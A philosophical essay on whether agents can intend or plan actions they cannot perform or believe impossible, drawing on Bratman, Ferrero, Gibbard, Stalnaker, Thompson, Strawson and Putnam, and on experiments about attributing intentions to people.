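Fred Adams denies that these agents intend the impossible thing and says they intend something else. On such a reading, the fisherman intends only to keep his son alive for as long as he can. Ludwig replies that this seems false. It is hard to tell from the fisherman's behaviour who is right, because he would stand the same way and make the same effort whether he was trying to save the boy or only to hold him up for as long as possible. The fisherman also tells his son to kick off his boots and swim for the island if he falls. This suggests that he wants the boy to live and not merely to die later, but it may also mean that he hasn't entirely given up hope.

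Adams also has a theoretical argument. A theory of trying has to explain what makes an attempt an attempt to do one particular thing rather than another. If what people believe doesn't limit what they can try to do, Adams argues, then Ludwig could try to fly across the Atlantic merely by typing the abstract of his paper, which is absurd. On Adams's account, an activity is an attempt to do A if the agent intends to do A, the intention causes the activity in the right way, and the agent doesn't believe that the activity has no chance of bringing A about.

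Ludwig points out that these conditions let in too much. If the batter merely holds his bat over the plate, he isn't attempting to hit the ball 50 metres, even if he doesn't believe it's impossible to send the ball that far this way. Ludwig suggests that the test is whether the agent can conceive of the activity as *designed* to bring about the result. He compares a defective wrench, which may be unable to turn a single bolt. It is still a wrench if a few small changes would make it a good one, whereas steel that came out of the factory as a sphere is not.

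Ludwig applies this to trying by starting from the world as the agent believes it is and asking how much would have to change for the activity to succeed. If I think my battery is too low, turning the key can still be an attempt to start the car, because a little more charge would make it work. But turning the key may not count if I think the car has no engine, however much I want to start it. The agent must also have a reason to try, and must use what he thinks is the most effective means available. Someone who has half an hour to reach a lecture and sets off on foot when he could drive isn't trying to get there on time.

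Ludwig considers a case in which a farm accident has severed his right arm. Even if he believes that surgeons have reattached it, nothing he does with the stump counts as trying to move the arm in the usual way, because trying to move an attached arm requires having one. If the arm is still there but has nerve damage, he can try to move it even though he believes that he will fail. So on Ludwig's view, the paralysed pianist could try to play, but a pianist without arms could not. The creature without muscles seems closer to the pianist without arms, since it has nothing to move.

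Holguín and Lederman (2024), in *Trying without fail*, agree with Ludwig that people can try to do what they believe impossible. Their example is someone who pushes against a brick wall, certain that it won't fall, to show shareholders how strong it is. If she were only pretending to try to push it over, the demonstration would be a fraud. They go further than Ludwig in that they think someone can try to trisect a 60-degree angle with straightedge and compass while knowing that it is mathematically impossible. No change to the world would make that attempt succeed, so Ludwig's test can't explain it.

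But Holguín and Lederman deny that trying requires intending. The woman at the wall may have no wish for it to fall, and might be horrified if it did. They also consider a chess player whose stronger friend would be devastated to lose, or to notice that the player wasn't making a real effort. The player tries his hardest to win, without wanting or intending to. If they are right, Ludwig's softball and battery examples show that people can *try* to do what they believe impossible, but not that they can intend to.

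The fisherman's case is harder to dismiss, since he wants above all to succeed. Holguín and Lederman suggest that when a rational person's reasons for trying to do something are all reasons for doing it, he intends to do it and doesn't rule out success. They could say that the fisherman retains some hope, or that he has a further reason for trying. Ludwig gives such a reason when he says it would have been ignoble not to try. A father might refuse to abandon his son whether or not it could help, and that reason doesn't show whether he intends to save him. So the example doesn't settle the matter, though it makes a blanket ban on such intentions look doubtful.

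### What people say about such cases

Philosophers' examples depend on readers agreeing that the agent intends the impossible thing. Buckwalter and colleagues tested whether people without a stake in the debate agree. They recruited 540 adults in the United States through an online platform and gave each person one of five short stories. The stories were about a soldier facing torture, a lifeguard facing a drowning swimmer, a heroin addict facing his cravings, a physicist called Sabrina with an unsolved proof, and a man called Jones whose car won't start. In half the versions, the agent believes success is impossible and says, for instance, "It's impossible but I will withstand the torture." In the other half, the agent believes success is possible.

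Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statement that the agent intends to do the task averaged 5.25 in the impossible versions and 6.32 in the possible ones. The agent's belief that the task was impossible lowered the ratings, but they stayed well above the midpoint of 4. Participants also tended to agree that the agent had *decided* to do it, with averages of 5.44 and 6.09. This is some evidence against Holguín and Lederman's view that someone certain she will fail to push a wall over can't properly say that she has decided to push it over.

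In the first experiment, some of the people who attributed an intention may not have accepted that the agent believed the task was impossible. Agreement with that statement averaged only 5.45 in the impossible versions, and Buckwalter and colleagues excluded nobody. The second experiment excluded the 20 of 310 participants who got the agent's belief wrong. It used only the story about Sabrina and made people choose between two answers. Some chose between "does intend" and "does not intend" to solve the proof, and others between "actually does intend" and "is only telling herself she intends".

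With the plain options, 94 per cent said that Sabrina intended to solve a proof she believed impossible. When people could say that she was only telling herself that she did, the figure fell to 46 per cent, no different from chance. Buckwalter and colleagues suggest that people given the plain options may just have been repeating Sabrina's own view of herself. They also suggest that people may think such an intention is possible but irrational, and want better evidence before they attribute it to her.

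A third experiment tested the second explanation by adding a sentence to the story in which Sabrina cancels all her other work and puts all her time, attention and resources into the proof. Now 82 per cent of participants said she actually intended to solve it, even though they could have said she was only telling herself that she did.

| Story and answer options | Sabrina believes it impossible | Sabrina believes it possible |
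|---|---|---|
| Original story, plain options | 62 of 66 (94%) | 77 of 77 (100%) |
| Original story, "only telling herself" option | 32 of 69 (46%) | 72 of 78 (92%) |
| Sabrina commits her resources, "only telling herself" option | 49 of 60 (82%) | 77 of 80 (96%) |

The added sentence may also have made people doubt Sabrina's pessimism. Of the 159 participants in the third experiment, 19 got her belief wrong and were excluded, leaving 60 in the impossible version and 80 in the possible one. If the groups started out about equal, most of the 19 had read that she thought the proof impossible. Even some who answered correctly may have suspected that a physicist who clears her diary still has a little hope. Buckwalter and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to accept it when they are told that something is completely impossible.

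The results count against Mele's and Davidson's conditions as accounts of what people ordinarily mean by "intend". They count less clearly against Grice, or against Marušić and Schwenkler, because Sabrina says "I will solve the proof" and nobody asked the participants whether she believed that she would. They may have taken her to believe both that she would solve it and that she couldn't. Buckwalter and colleagues point out that the experiments also don't show that intending the impossible is rational or common.

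The experiments also varied only what the agents believed, not what they could do. Every agent could at least try, so no participant judged a bearer who was unable even to begin. The soldier can keep silent for another minute, the lifeguard can press on the swimmer's chest, and Jones can turn the key. Once participants read that Sabrina had cancelled her other work, most rejected the idea that she was only telling herself she intended to solve the proof. A story about the creature without muscles could not include such a detail, because cancelling work is an action.

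## Checking what the state does in the bearer's thinking

Bratman's planning theory (*Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, 1987) explains why it should matter that Sabrina cancelled her other work. He held that an intention differs from even a very strong desire largely in how it affects someone's thinking between the decision and the act. That period can last for months without the person moving at all, so it is an obvious place to look for a plan in someone who can't move.

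### From the decision to the act

Suppose a conductor is torn between performing Brahms's Fourth Symphony and a Dvořák symphony in June, and in January she settles the question by deciding on the Brahms. Deciding on it isn't the same as concluding that it is better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman argued against Davidson that people can choose between two options when they know that neither is best. Her decision also doesn't become another reason for the Brahms. If it did, people could improve the case for a bad choice just by making it.

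Deciding also differs from predicting. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a hypothetical volunteer in a psychology experiment who has a brain chip that controls his thoughts and behaviour. The experimenters tell him that they will send him for a walk at lunchtime, so he predicts that he will go, but he has not thereby decided to. A decision would also give him a view of his future, but that view would be based on reasons for going rather than evidence that he will.

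After Monday the conductor, like the traveller who has decided on Japan, treats the question as closed and doesn't go over the arguments again every morning.

The conductor's plan is still partial, because she hasn't worked out how many rehearsals she needs or where to seat the second violins. She has decided on the end and now has to find the means. Bratman's norm of *means-end coherence* is that it is irrational to intend an end, believe that one must intend a certain means to achieve it, and not intend the means. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, gives an example from John Broome that shows why the belief has to be about *intending* the means. Someone who intends to fly to Venice tomorrow has to be awake at six, but he needn't intend to wake up, because he believes his neighbour's donkey will wake him by braying at six, as it does every morning. The conductor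 can't expect the hall to be booked unless she intends to book it, so she must either intend to book it or give up the concert.

The decision also rules out other options. She is invited to judge a competition in Vienna in the same week of June. She doesn't weigh Vienna against the Brahms again, because going to Vienna isn't an option as long as she intends to conduct that week. This follows from Bratman's norm of *consistency*, which requires that someone be able to carry out all her plans together if her beliefs are true. Whether she meets the norm depends on her beliefs, not on the actual state of her body, so an incapacity she doesn't know about doesn't violate it.

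Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, says that plans settle practical issues, pose problems of means, filter the solutions and guide action. The first three can happen entirely in thought. But in 1987 Bratman defined intentions as "conduct-controlling pro-attitudes", so he wasn't proposing that those three are enough to make a state a plan.

### The conductor in hospital

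Suppose a fall permanently paralysed the conductor's arms on the Sunday before she made this decision. The surgeon hasn't spoken to her yet, and she assumes the feeling will return within weeks. On Monday, lying in bed, she settles on the Brahms and gives up the idea of going to Vienna. She remembers that the hall is free for only six sessions, so she decides to rehearse the strings alone in the first two and to take the finale one variation at a time. She has had no visitors and has told nobody what she has decided.

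By Monday night, her thinking has everything Bratman describes. She has settled a question, worked on the means within real limits and ruled out a competing engagement. An uninjured conductor with the same beliefs might have had exactly the same thoughts. Only guidance of action is missing, and that will come on Tuesday, when she asks her agent to write to Vienna. That letter will be an action based on the plan, although it isn't conducting.

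The norms also apply to her in a way they don't to someone with a wish. If she had decided to go to Vienna as well, she would have been inconsistent, whereas someone who merely wishes to be in both places has made no mistake.

*Conditional Intentions* (Ferrero 2009) offers a way to describe the mismatch between the conductor's thinking and the state of her arms. Ferrero uses *preconditions* for the circumstances that must hold for someone to be able to act, such as not being paralysed. He writes "x intends to [PRE P] φ" for an intention to do φ with the precondition P. If the agent takes P for granted, P becomes part of what Ferrero calls her cognitive background, and the formula becomes "x intends to [GIVEN P] φ". On Monday, the conductor intends to [GIVEN working arms] conduct the Brahms, because she takes her arms for granted and would not think to mention them.

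Ferrero says that an intention becomes *moot* when the agent loses the ability to carry it out. The conductor's intention would have been moot from the start, since she had already lost the use of her arms when she formed it. But a moot intention is still an intention, because Ferrero says that an agent who discovers that a precondition will never hold has to drop her intention, and she could hardly drop one she didn't have. He also writes that nobody can intend to do something impossible, but when he applies his norms, he considers what the agent *believes* to be impossible. On that reading, the conductor has a plan on Monday, which she would give up if she knew more.

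### When she learns the truth

On Wednesday, the surgeon explains that the damage is permanent, and the conductor believes him. In Ferrero's notation, having working arms changes from a background condition to a precondition, and she knows it will never hold. If she still intends to conduct in June, she violates the norm of consistency.

The norm is about what she ought to do, and people don't always do what they ought to. As with the pianist at supper, philosophers who think that nobody can intend what she believes impossible will say that her plan has ended. But if one treats the norm as a standard that people can fail to meet, there are three possibilities. She may irrationally keep the plan, be left with a wish to conduct the Brahms, or go on choosing tempos and seating plans as a rehearsal in imagination, supposing that her arms work.

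She could say "I'm going to do the Brahms in June" in all three cases, and her mental images of the concert could be equally vivid. The effects of these thoughts on the rest of her thinking would be more informative.

| What happens | If she still has a plan | If she has a wish | If she is rehearsing in imagination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conservatoire offers her teaching in the week of the concert | She counts the week as taken | She is free to accept, perhaps sadly | She is free to accept, and can go on imagining |
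| She thinks about her arms | She looks for a way round the problem | She regrets it | She supposes that they work |
| She finds the Brahms and the Dvořák equally good | She has to pick one | She can want both | She can work out both |
| A second concert falls on the same evening | She has to drop one | She can want both | She can imagine both |

The second row may be the most useful, because it shows which facts her thinking has to take into account. A planner who can't lift a baton has a problem, and she might wonder whether an orchestra could follow her head and eyes. If it could, she would have a new plan that she might be able to carry out. Someone imagining the concert doesn't have this problem, because she can simply suppose that her arms work.

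Ferrero suggests another sign. In Mozart's *Don Giovanni*, Elvira intends to kill Giovanni if she finds him. Ferrero says that this doesn't oblige her to look for him, but that she would give up the intention if she deliberately withdrew from the world. Similarly, if the surgeon had mentioned a drug trial with a tiny chance of success, someone who still planned to conduct would have a reason not to make herself ineligible for it. The conductor in the example believes that nothing will help, so she sees no chance of conducting that she could protect, and this test can't distinguish her plan from a wish.

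The other signs can mislead too. She might refuse the teaching because she is grieving. And someone with a real aim doesn't always exclude what conflicts with it. Núñez discusses a video game, adapted from Bratman, in which the player wins by hitting either of two targets. She has a gun in each hand and improves her chances by shooting at both, although hitting one ends the game before she can hit the other. Some philosophers say that she rationally intends to hit each target. Núñez proposes a norm they could accept, on which it is irrational to intend one thing while believing that *intending* it would prevent another thing one intends. The player doesn't believe that intending to hit one target would prevent her from hitting the other, because she isn't confident enough of her aim.

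Bratman answered that the player intends only to *try* to hit each target, and "endeavours" to hit it. If he is right, people can pursue a goal seriously without having a plan to achieve it, so after Wednesday the conductor might endeavour to conduct, as an alternative to planning, wishing or fantasising. But the player has a real chance of hitting either target, whereas the conductor believes she has no chance of conducting, so it isn't clear what her endeavouring would consist of.

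A real plan can also do very little in someone's thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a plan to blink tomorrow at three in the afternoon, which needs no preparation. So a state may still be a plan even if it leaves its bearer no steps to work out and rules out almost no other options.

### Planning to be Caesar

The philosopher Allan Gibbard uses "plan" much more broadly. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), he discusses planning what to do if one is Caesar at the Rubicon, the river Caesar crossed with his army to begin a civil war. Nobody alive will ever be in that position. Gibbard needs such plans because he thinks judging what someone should do is a kind of planning. On his view, if you think Caesar should have turned back, you plan to turn back in the case of being Caesar, in exactly his circumstances.

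Ayars (2021), in *Deciding for Others*, discusses a similar case of Gibbard's in which Sherlock Holmes thinks about what his landlady, Mrs Hudson, should do. Holmes can't reach her tonight, so his conclusion can't guide her. Gibbard says that Holmes is still doing a kind of hypothetical planning, and thinks "as if he could plan" for being in her plight. Ayars points out that Holmes's plan is for *being* Mrs Hudson, not just for being in a similar situation. Holmes can't be Mrs Hudson, so he will never have an occasion to use the plan.

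One can object that Holmes is only pretending, since he works out what to do on the supposition that he is Mrs Hudson but commits himself to nothing. Ayars reports that Cullity, Gregory and others have a slightly different doubt. They wonder why people would bother to plan for situations they know will never arise.

Gibbard replies that such planning is a "rehearsal for life", because practising on other people's problems helps us deal with our own. Ayars raises the objection that people also have views about what the president of Venezuela or a character in a fantasy novel ought to do, and that it is hard to believe our ancestors gained much from such practice. Gibbard can add that people have come to find this planning fascinating in itself. Ayars has some sympathy with the objection but doesn't think it refutes Gibbard.

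Those replies explain why people might do this kind of thinking. They don't show that it involves a commitment, and "rehearsal" is just what someone who suspects pretence would call it. Gibbard has a better answer in his account of consistency. He represents a plan as a set of *hyperplans*, each of which specifies what is permitted in every situation that anyone could be in. Suppose that there are only two situations, being Caesar at the river and being you at a station, and that Caesar can cross or turn back while you can board or wait. If each hyperplan permits exactly one act in each situation, there are four hyperplans:

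1. cross, board
2. cross, wait
3. turn back, board
4. turn back, wait

A plan to cross if you are Caesar consists of hyperplans 1 and 2, and a plan to turn back if you are Caesar consists of 3 and 4. The two sets share no members, so the plans are inconsistent. This calculation doesn't depend on whether you could ever be Caesar.

So plans that no one could carry out can be subject to a standard of consistency. But the crime novelist's recipe has to be consistent too, and she hasn't decided to rob anyone. Holmes's plan for Mrs Hudson may have to fit with his other views about what people should do, but it needn't rule out anything he intends to do on Tuesday.

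*Expressivism and Collectives* shows how broadly Gibbard uses the word "plan". On his account, someone who thinks the United States ought not to have invaded Iraq has a contingency plan for being in the circumstances the United States faced. No individual has the general ability to do what a country does, and the paper treats this as a problem for Gibbard's theory.

The conductor can have a plan of Gibbard's kind after Wednesday. She may still think that a conductor with working arms should rehearse the finale one variation at a time, and on Gibbard's account she plans to do so if she is such a conductor. But a critic who has never conducted could have the same plan. It would be more natural to call this an opinion about how to rehearse Brahms, and it doesn't show that the conductor is settled on rehearsing the finale herself.

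Ayars's own theory locates the commitment differently, because it treats judging that Mary should leave her marriage as deciding *for* Mary that she leave. Such a decision works well when it motivates Mary, rather than the person who made it. Ayars finds similar decisions in ordinary delegation, where one person lets another settle a question for her. Suppose that a conductor's assistant takes over the June concert and has agreed to rehearse however the conductor decides. The conductor can then settle how he will rehearse, even though she can't do it herself. But as with the pianist and his student, she isn't thereby settled on conducting the concert herself.

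### Conditions that never come true

A plan for being Caesar looks like an ordinary conditional intention, such as a nurse's intention to change a patient's dressing tomorrow if he is still alive. The nurse intends more than to make a conditional statement true. In logic, the material conditional C ⊃ φ ("if C, then φ") is true whenever C is false. If she intended only to make the conditional true, she could carry out her intention by killing the patient. Likewise, you would already have carried out a plan to turn back if you are Caesar, because you aren't Caesar.

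Ferrero rejects this reading because he thinks carrying out an intention is an achievement, and not being Caesar isn't one. He writes a conditional intention as "φ IF C", and says that the only way to carry it out is to do φ when C holds. The intention is moot if C can no longer hold or never could, so a plan for what to do if one is Caesar is moot from the beginning and gives the planner no guidance. Ludwig's account leads to a similar result. He takes conditional intentions to be commitments to contingency plans, made before the agent knows whether the condition holds, and someone who knows that he isn't Caesar already knows that it doesn't.

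An intention can affect its bearer's thinking before its condition comes true. Masetto, another character in the opera, intends to beat Giovanni if Giovanni tries to seduce Masetto's fiancée. Masetto hopes that this won't happen and may do his best to prevent it. But he already has to be ready for it, and he can't make other plans that would leave him unable to act. Holmes, by contrast, has nothing to prepare and no options to keep open.

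After Wednesday, the conductor might say, like the pianist at supper, that she will conduct the Brahms if her arms recover. Ferrero agrees with Davidson that this kind of "if" differs from Masetto's, since Masetto could beat Giovanni unprovoked but doesn't intend to. Once the conductor is sure that her arms won't recover, her intention is moot even with the "if".

### Is the thinking enough?

The best argument that a state's role in the bearer's thinking is enough to make it a plan starts from the uninjured conductor, who has the same beliefs and makes the same decision on the same Monday. Everyone agrees that she has a plan that night. Her plan already exists before June, and it would still have been a plan on Monday if a bus had killed her on Tuesday. The paralysed conductor has settled the same question, solved the same problems and given up the same trip to Vienna. If the condition of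 their arms matters only when they come to lift them, it can't make a difference on Monday, so the paralysed conductor has a plan too.

Someone who thinks a plan requires a present disposition to act can reply that the two conductors already differ on Monday, because only one has the connections through which her decision could move her arms. But this critic would still have to explain why those connections affect whether a state is a plan, when neither conductor's thinking depends on them.

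But someone can do all the same thinking without being settled on anything. Imagine a retired accountant whose hobby is running an orchestra in his head. He chooses a programme, allows himself six rehearsals, refuses to let two concerts clash and never goes back on a choice. He is working out a recipe under strict rules, but he doesn't intend to conduct anything. If the inner role consisted only of closing questions, finding means and excluding conflicts, he would have a plan to conduct. So these activities don't make a state a plan when they all take place within a supposition.

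The accountant's imaginary concerts have no connection to his real diary. He can "conduct" on Friday evening and also go to dinner with his sister. On Monday, the conductor really has given up Vienna. Her decision about the Brahms limits what she may decide about everything else, which is a good reason to say that she has a plan despite her paralysis. After Wednesday, her case depends on whether the decision still has that effect. If she goes on choosing tempos but accepts the teaching in June, she is doing much the same as the accountant.

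The creature without muscles or voice is harder to judge because it can't perform any outward act, so its decision to move into the shade can't exclude another, such as going to dinner. Bratman originally defended his norms by arguing that following them helps people get what they want in the long run, but being consistent can't get this creature anything outside itself. He later argued that consistency and coherence also make it possible for people to govern themselves, which is valuable in its own right. This reason might apply to the creature, since it might govern its own thinking. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, among others, deny that there are separate demands of coherence and say that there are only reasons for acting. If they are right, it is hard to see what demands a decision to move could place on a creature that can't act.

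The creature may still have plans about its own thinking. It might decide to think about the rock now and the cold later, and then carry out that plan. Its decision to move into the shade could compete with such plans, for example if it stopped attending to something else to work out when the shade would reach a particular spot. But a daydream about the shade could take up its attention in the same way.

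## Deciding whether a plan must be able to lead to action

Anyone who denies that the paralysed conductor had a plan on that Monday in January has to explain why the state of her arms should matter months before the concert. Two theories of intention offer an answer. One is that having a plan means being disposed to act, and the other is that it means having already begun to act.

### Plans as dispositions to act

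On a *dispositional account*, to have a mental state is to be disposed to act, think or feel in certain ways under certain conditions. This is a little like the solubility of sugar, which is soluble even if it stays in a dry jar, because it would dissolve in water. Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) gives a well-known formula for desire: someone desires that P if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if her beliefs were true.

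The clause about beliefs deals with an old objection to behaviourism. As Block mentions in *Troubles with Functionalism*, critics had argued that desiring a goal can't simply be a disposition to do whatever leads to it. Pollack's caller wants to talk to Kathy, who has gone home, so she should ring her there. But the caller thinks Kathy is still in hospital, so she is disposed to ring the hospital instead. That would work if her belief were true, so Stalnaker's formula correctly implies that she wants to talk to Kathy.

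The "if" in the formula applies to whether her acts would succeed, not to whether she would perform them. She must be disposed to pick up the phone as things are. We therefore look for acts that someone is disposed to perform and ask what those acts would achieve if her beliefs were true. A creature that wrongly believes it has muscles isn't disposed to perform any such acts, so its mistake doesn't help it satisfy the formula. The formula is easy to misread as describing what someone would do if her beliefs were true. On that reading, the creature would count as disposed to move, because it would have muscles if it were right.

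A formula for plans also has to cover being settled on the act and having some idea of how to do it. *Getting What You Want* (Grant and Phillips-Brown 2019) argues that even a desire may not be satisfied by every way its object could come true. For example, Millie wants to drink milk, but spoiled milk would not satisfy any desire she has. So a rough formula might be that someone plans to do A if she is disposed, without a fresh decision, to act in ways that would amount to doing A as she means to, if her beliefs were true.

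At breakfast, before he hears the diagnosis, the paralysed pianist is disposed to tell the promoter that he is coming and to ask a nurse to wheel him to the hall. If his arms were only numb, as he believes, these acts would get him to the keyboard in time, and he would presumably play. It is less clear whether he is disposed to play. If we set that question aside, he has a plan at breakfast according to the formula. At supper he believes that he can't play, and if that belief were true, nothing he could do would amount to playing. So according to the formula he has no plan at supper. Davidson's condition gave the same result, but the formula does so without a separate rule about belief.

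Stalnaker's formula for desire seems to leave out some real desires. A widow may want her husband back while believing that nothing could bring him back. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, calls such desires "helpless" and points out that it would be wrong to treat the desires of the bereaved as mere whims. Grief may well dispose her to do things, such as laying a place for him at dinner, but not because she thinks he will come. It doesn't follow that the formula for plans is wrong too, because nobody would say that the widow *plans* to have her husband back.

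Other dispositional accounts are broader. Owens (2014) defends one that includes dispositions to think and feel, and traces it to Ryle. Block describes functionalism, roughly, as the view that each type of mental state is a disposition to act in certain ways and to have certain other mental states. The muscleless creature might be disposed to keep working out where the shade will fall and to feel disappointed when clouds hide the sun. If such dispositions were enough by themselves, it could have a plan without being able to act, but the retired accountant with the imaginary orchestra has plenty of them and no plan. If Block's description strictly requires both kinds of disposition, the creature has at most the second kind.

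### Intending as being on the way

A man can be crossing a road even if a car hits him as he steps off the kerb and he never reaches the other side. The philosophers Michael Thompson, Richard Moran and Martin Stone base a theory of intention on this feature of verbs like "is crossing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "Kieran is visiting the zoo next Thursday" sounds fine today, even if Kieran has done nothing about it yet. On Thompson's view, Kieran's intention is a very early stage of the visit itself, not a mental state that will later cause it. So little of the visit has happened at this stage that it might be odd to mention it.

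One argument for the theory is that it explains why people intend *to do* things. If someone is on the way to doing something, that thing must be an action rather than a mere state of affairs. "I intend that I will have got home" suggests that I don't care whether I have any part in getting there, which isn't what "I intend to go home" means.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now concludes that the object of an intention is "something one might do". Its 2014 revision had "something one can do", which, read strictly, would immediately rule out the paralysed pianist's plan. But the argument is about the kind of thing a person can intend, and playing a sonata is that kind of thing, as are moving into the shade and copying a program. The argument doesn't show that a person must be able to do what they intend. If the theory requires that ability, the requirement has to come from the idea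 of being on the way.

In 1992, the linguist Fred Landman discussed sentences that bear on this question. "Mary was crossing the street" can be true even if a truck hit her halfway. "Mary was wiping out the Roman army" seems false if she attacked it alone and killed a few soldiers before the others killed her. Landman's explanation is roughly that we imagine the event continuing past whatever stopped it, but only as long as this remains a reasonable prospect. Without the truck, Mary would have reached the other side. With one fewer soldier against her, she would still have had little chance of wiping out the army, because there were thousands more.

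By this test, the tied pianist may be on the way to playing, since she will play if someone cuts the ropes. The paralysed pianist seems closer to Mary and the army. He still couldn't play if an obstacle such as a locked door were removed, and there is no reasonable prospect that his nerves will regrow before the concert. If intending to play is being on the way to playing, he doesn't intend to play, even at breakfast.

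That can't be right about Mary, though. She may well have intended to wipe out the Roman army, and it would be hard to explain why she attacked it if she hadn't. Similarly, at breakfast, the nurse, who hasn't heard the diagnosis, explains the pianist's phone call by saying, "He's ringing the piano tuner because he's playing tonight." The doctor would correct her, but could still say that he is ringing because he *intends* to play tonight. Thompson's theory draws support from how closely these two kinds of explanation usually fit together, but here only the explanation by intention works.

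Thompson can reply that progress may be "vestigial or ineffectual", in the Encyclopedia's phrase, and that Mary had made some such progress. This avoids the counterexample, but the theory then no longer implies that the pianist has no plan, because a telephone call to the tuner may count as ineffectual progress.

The creature can't telephone anyone, but it can calculate when the shade will reach the next rock. The Encyclopedia distinguishes between preparing to bake, by buying flour and eggs, and starting to bake, by turning on the oven a week later. If preparation counts as being on the way, perhaps the creature's calculation does too. A critic will say that buying eggs is preparation only because it puts someone in a position to bake, whereas the calculation doesn't put the creature in a position to move. But a tuned piano doesn't put the pianist in a position to play either, so if his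 call to the tuner counts, this can't be the reason for excluding the calculation.

### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality*, Galen Strawson argues against the idea that desires must involve dispositions to behave. He imagines the Weather Watchers, a race of beings who are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) quotes the central passage. The Weather Watchers have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, and they understand that they live in an objective, spatial world. But they are "constitutionally incapable of any sort of behavior", and not even disposed to behave. If such a race is possible, a Weather Watcher can want the sun to come out without being disposed to do anything about it.

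In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley thinks the Weather Watchers story succeeds against the view that wanting is a disposition to act. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker accept that view and deny that the Weather Watchers have any desires. According to Atheist Ethicist, to rule out such desires they add the condition that someone desires something only if there is at least one type of act that she doesn't regard as useless for bringing it about.

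This condition doesn't exclude every Weather Watcher, as Döring and Eker need it to. It would exclude one that wants sunshine and realises that nothing it could do would affect the clouds. But another might want to be in the shade and think, correctly, that moving two metres to the left would put it there. This one thinks it can't move, but it doesn't think moving would be useless, so it meets the condition. To exclude it, Döring and Eker would have to require that it can perform the act, or at least believes that it can.

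Atheist Ethicist is willing to imagine Weather Watchers with desires but doubts that anyone would have reason to attribute desires to real creatures of this kind. People use desires to explain and predict behaviour, much as physicists use forces to explain movement. Two forces that always cancelled each other out might exist, but nobody would have reason to believe in them. This worry about evidence applies at least as strongly to plans, which are supposed to support more detailed predictions than desires do.

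Strawson's list of what the Weather Watchers have doesn't mention intentions. Elsewhere in the book he discusses Louis, who is in a dreamless sleep and intends to go to Paris next week. Strawson attributes this example to an objector who thinks that beliefs and intentions continue without any experience. But Louis is a normal human being who can buy a ticket when he wakes up, so the example doesn't suggest that a Weather Watcher could intend anything.

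We can repeat the thought experiment with intentions by imagining a Weather Watcher that isn't disposed to behave but is settled on moving into the shade. Many people will be less sure that this is coherent than they were about its wanting the shade, and there are two reasons to think their hesitation is justified.

Strawson's account of desire doesn't require a disposition to act. Roughley quotes him as holding that the "fundamental and only essential element" of desire is wanting or liking something, and says that he connects this closely with pleasant and unpleasant experience. A creature can like the shade without being able to move. No comparable account is available for intentions, because being settled on something isn't a way of liking it, as when people intend to have teeth pulled.

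Desires can also be about almost anything. Milligan argues that someone can desire any intelligible state of affairs, and he gives this example. Mr X has written a paper claiming that Torter, a strange substance on a distant planet, is nothing but water. His friend Mr Y has no interest in Torter, but he wants X to be right, so he wants Torter to be water. Y's desire is genuine, although nothing he could do would affect Torter's chemistry. But Y can't intend that Torter be water, or at least he can't plan to make it so. These reasons for thinking that a desire need not be able to lead to action therefore don't apply to plans.

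For the same reason, it would be a mistake to transfer Strawson's conclusion to a language model. He defines a mental being as one capable of experience. He assumes that the machines of his day had no experience, though he thinks it would be foolish to claim that no machine ever could. Anyone who uses the Weather Watchers to argue that a language model has plans would first have to show that the model resembles them in the relevant way, and Strawson would not accept similar information processing as enough.

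### Pain that nobody shows

Putnam's argument against behaviourism may be more useful for plans, although it is about pain. In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam (1965) imagines a community of "super-spartans", adults who have trained themselves never to wince, scream or cry, but who calmly report that they are in agony. He then imagines "X-worlders", who suppress even the reports and pretend not to know what pain is. One of them might think that he will scream if the pain goes on for another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family. Putnam sees no contradiction in this, so he concludes that being in pain does not logically entail anything about behaviour.

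Putnam's X-worlders could scream, and keeping quiet takes them a great effort of will. They seem to be excellent planners, since they intend to hide their pain and succeed every day. So their case can't show that a creature with no power to act could have plans. But Putnam also explains why pain and behaviour can occur separately, and that explanation might extend to plans.

Putnam compares pain with a disease. When scientists discovered that a virus causes polio, doctors said that some patients with every symptom but no virus had never had polio. "Polio" had meant the disease normally responsible for certain symptoms, and a disease isn't made of its symptoms. Similarly, he thinks pain causes wincing and screaming and is not made of them. One could say that a plan is the state normally responsible for certain kinds of coordinated conduct. Once we know what that state is in ordinary people,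 we can look for it in someone who doesn't show that conduct.

The comparison works well for the paralysed pianist. If his injury is below the brain, the state that would have sent him to the keyboard last week may still be present and unchanged, so it is natural to give it the same name. The comparison is harder to apply to the creature. Neither it nor its ancestors have ever moved, so none of its states normally causes behaviour. Someone would have to identify the state in other beings and then find it in the creature.

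Putnam describes how we might find evidence that the X-worlders are in pain. In his example, human brains emit "V-waves" that scientists can decode into unspoken thoughts, and the same method turns the X-worlders' V-waves into coherent English about pain. Chance couldn't plausibly produce that, so it would be reasonable to accept that the X-worlders are in pain. But new evidence could overturn this conclusion, for example if the X-worlders also emitted "W-waves" that decoded into jokes about how well the V-waves were fooling the visitors.

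If scientists decoded the creature's V-waves and read "I am going to move into the shade", they would learn something, but not whether the creature was settled on moving, because it could have the same thought while only wishing or imagining. Pain is easier to read off because, as Putnam says, nobody can hallucinate pain. Someone who can't distinguish her situation from being in pain is in pain. But seeming to yourself to have a plan doesn't guarantee that you have one. Many participants in Buckwalter and colleagues' experiments thought that Sabrina might only be telling herself that she intended to solve the proof.

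Putnam's final principle is that anything in the same state as a human in pain, in all *relevant* respects, is in pain too. The corresponding principle for plans is just as safe, but it can't settle the disagreement about the conductor, because the two sides disagree about whether working nerves are relevant.

### When something blocks the disposition

A defender of the dispositional account can argue that the paralysed pianist still has a plan because he is still disposed to play, and the nerve damage masks that disposition. A glass wrapped in foam is likewise still fragile, although it won't break when someone drops it.

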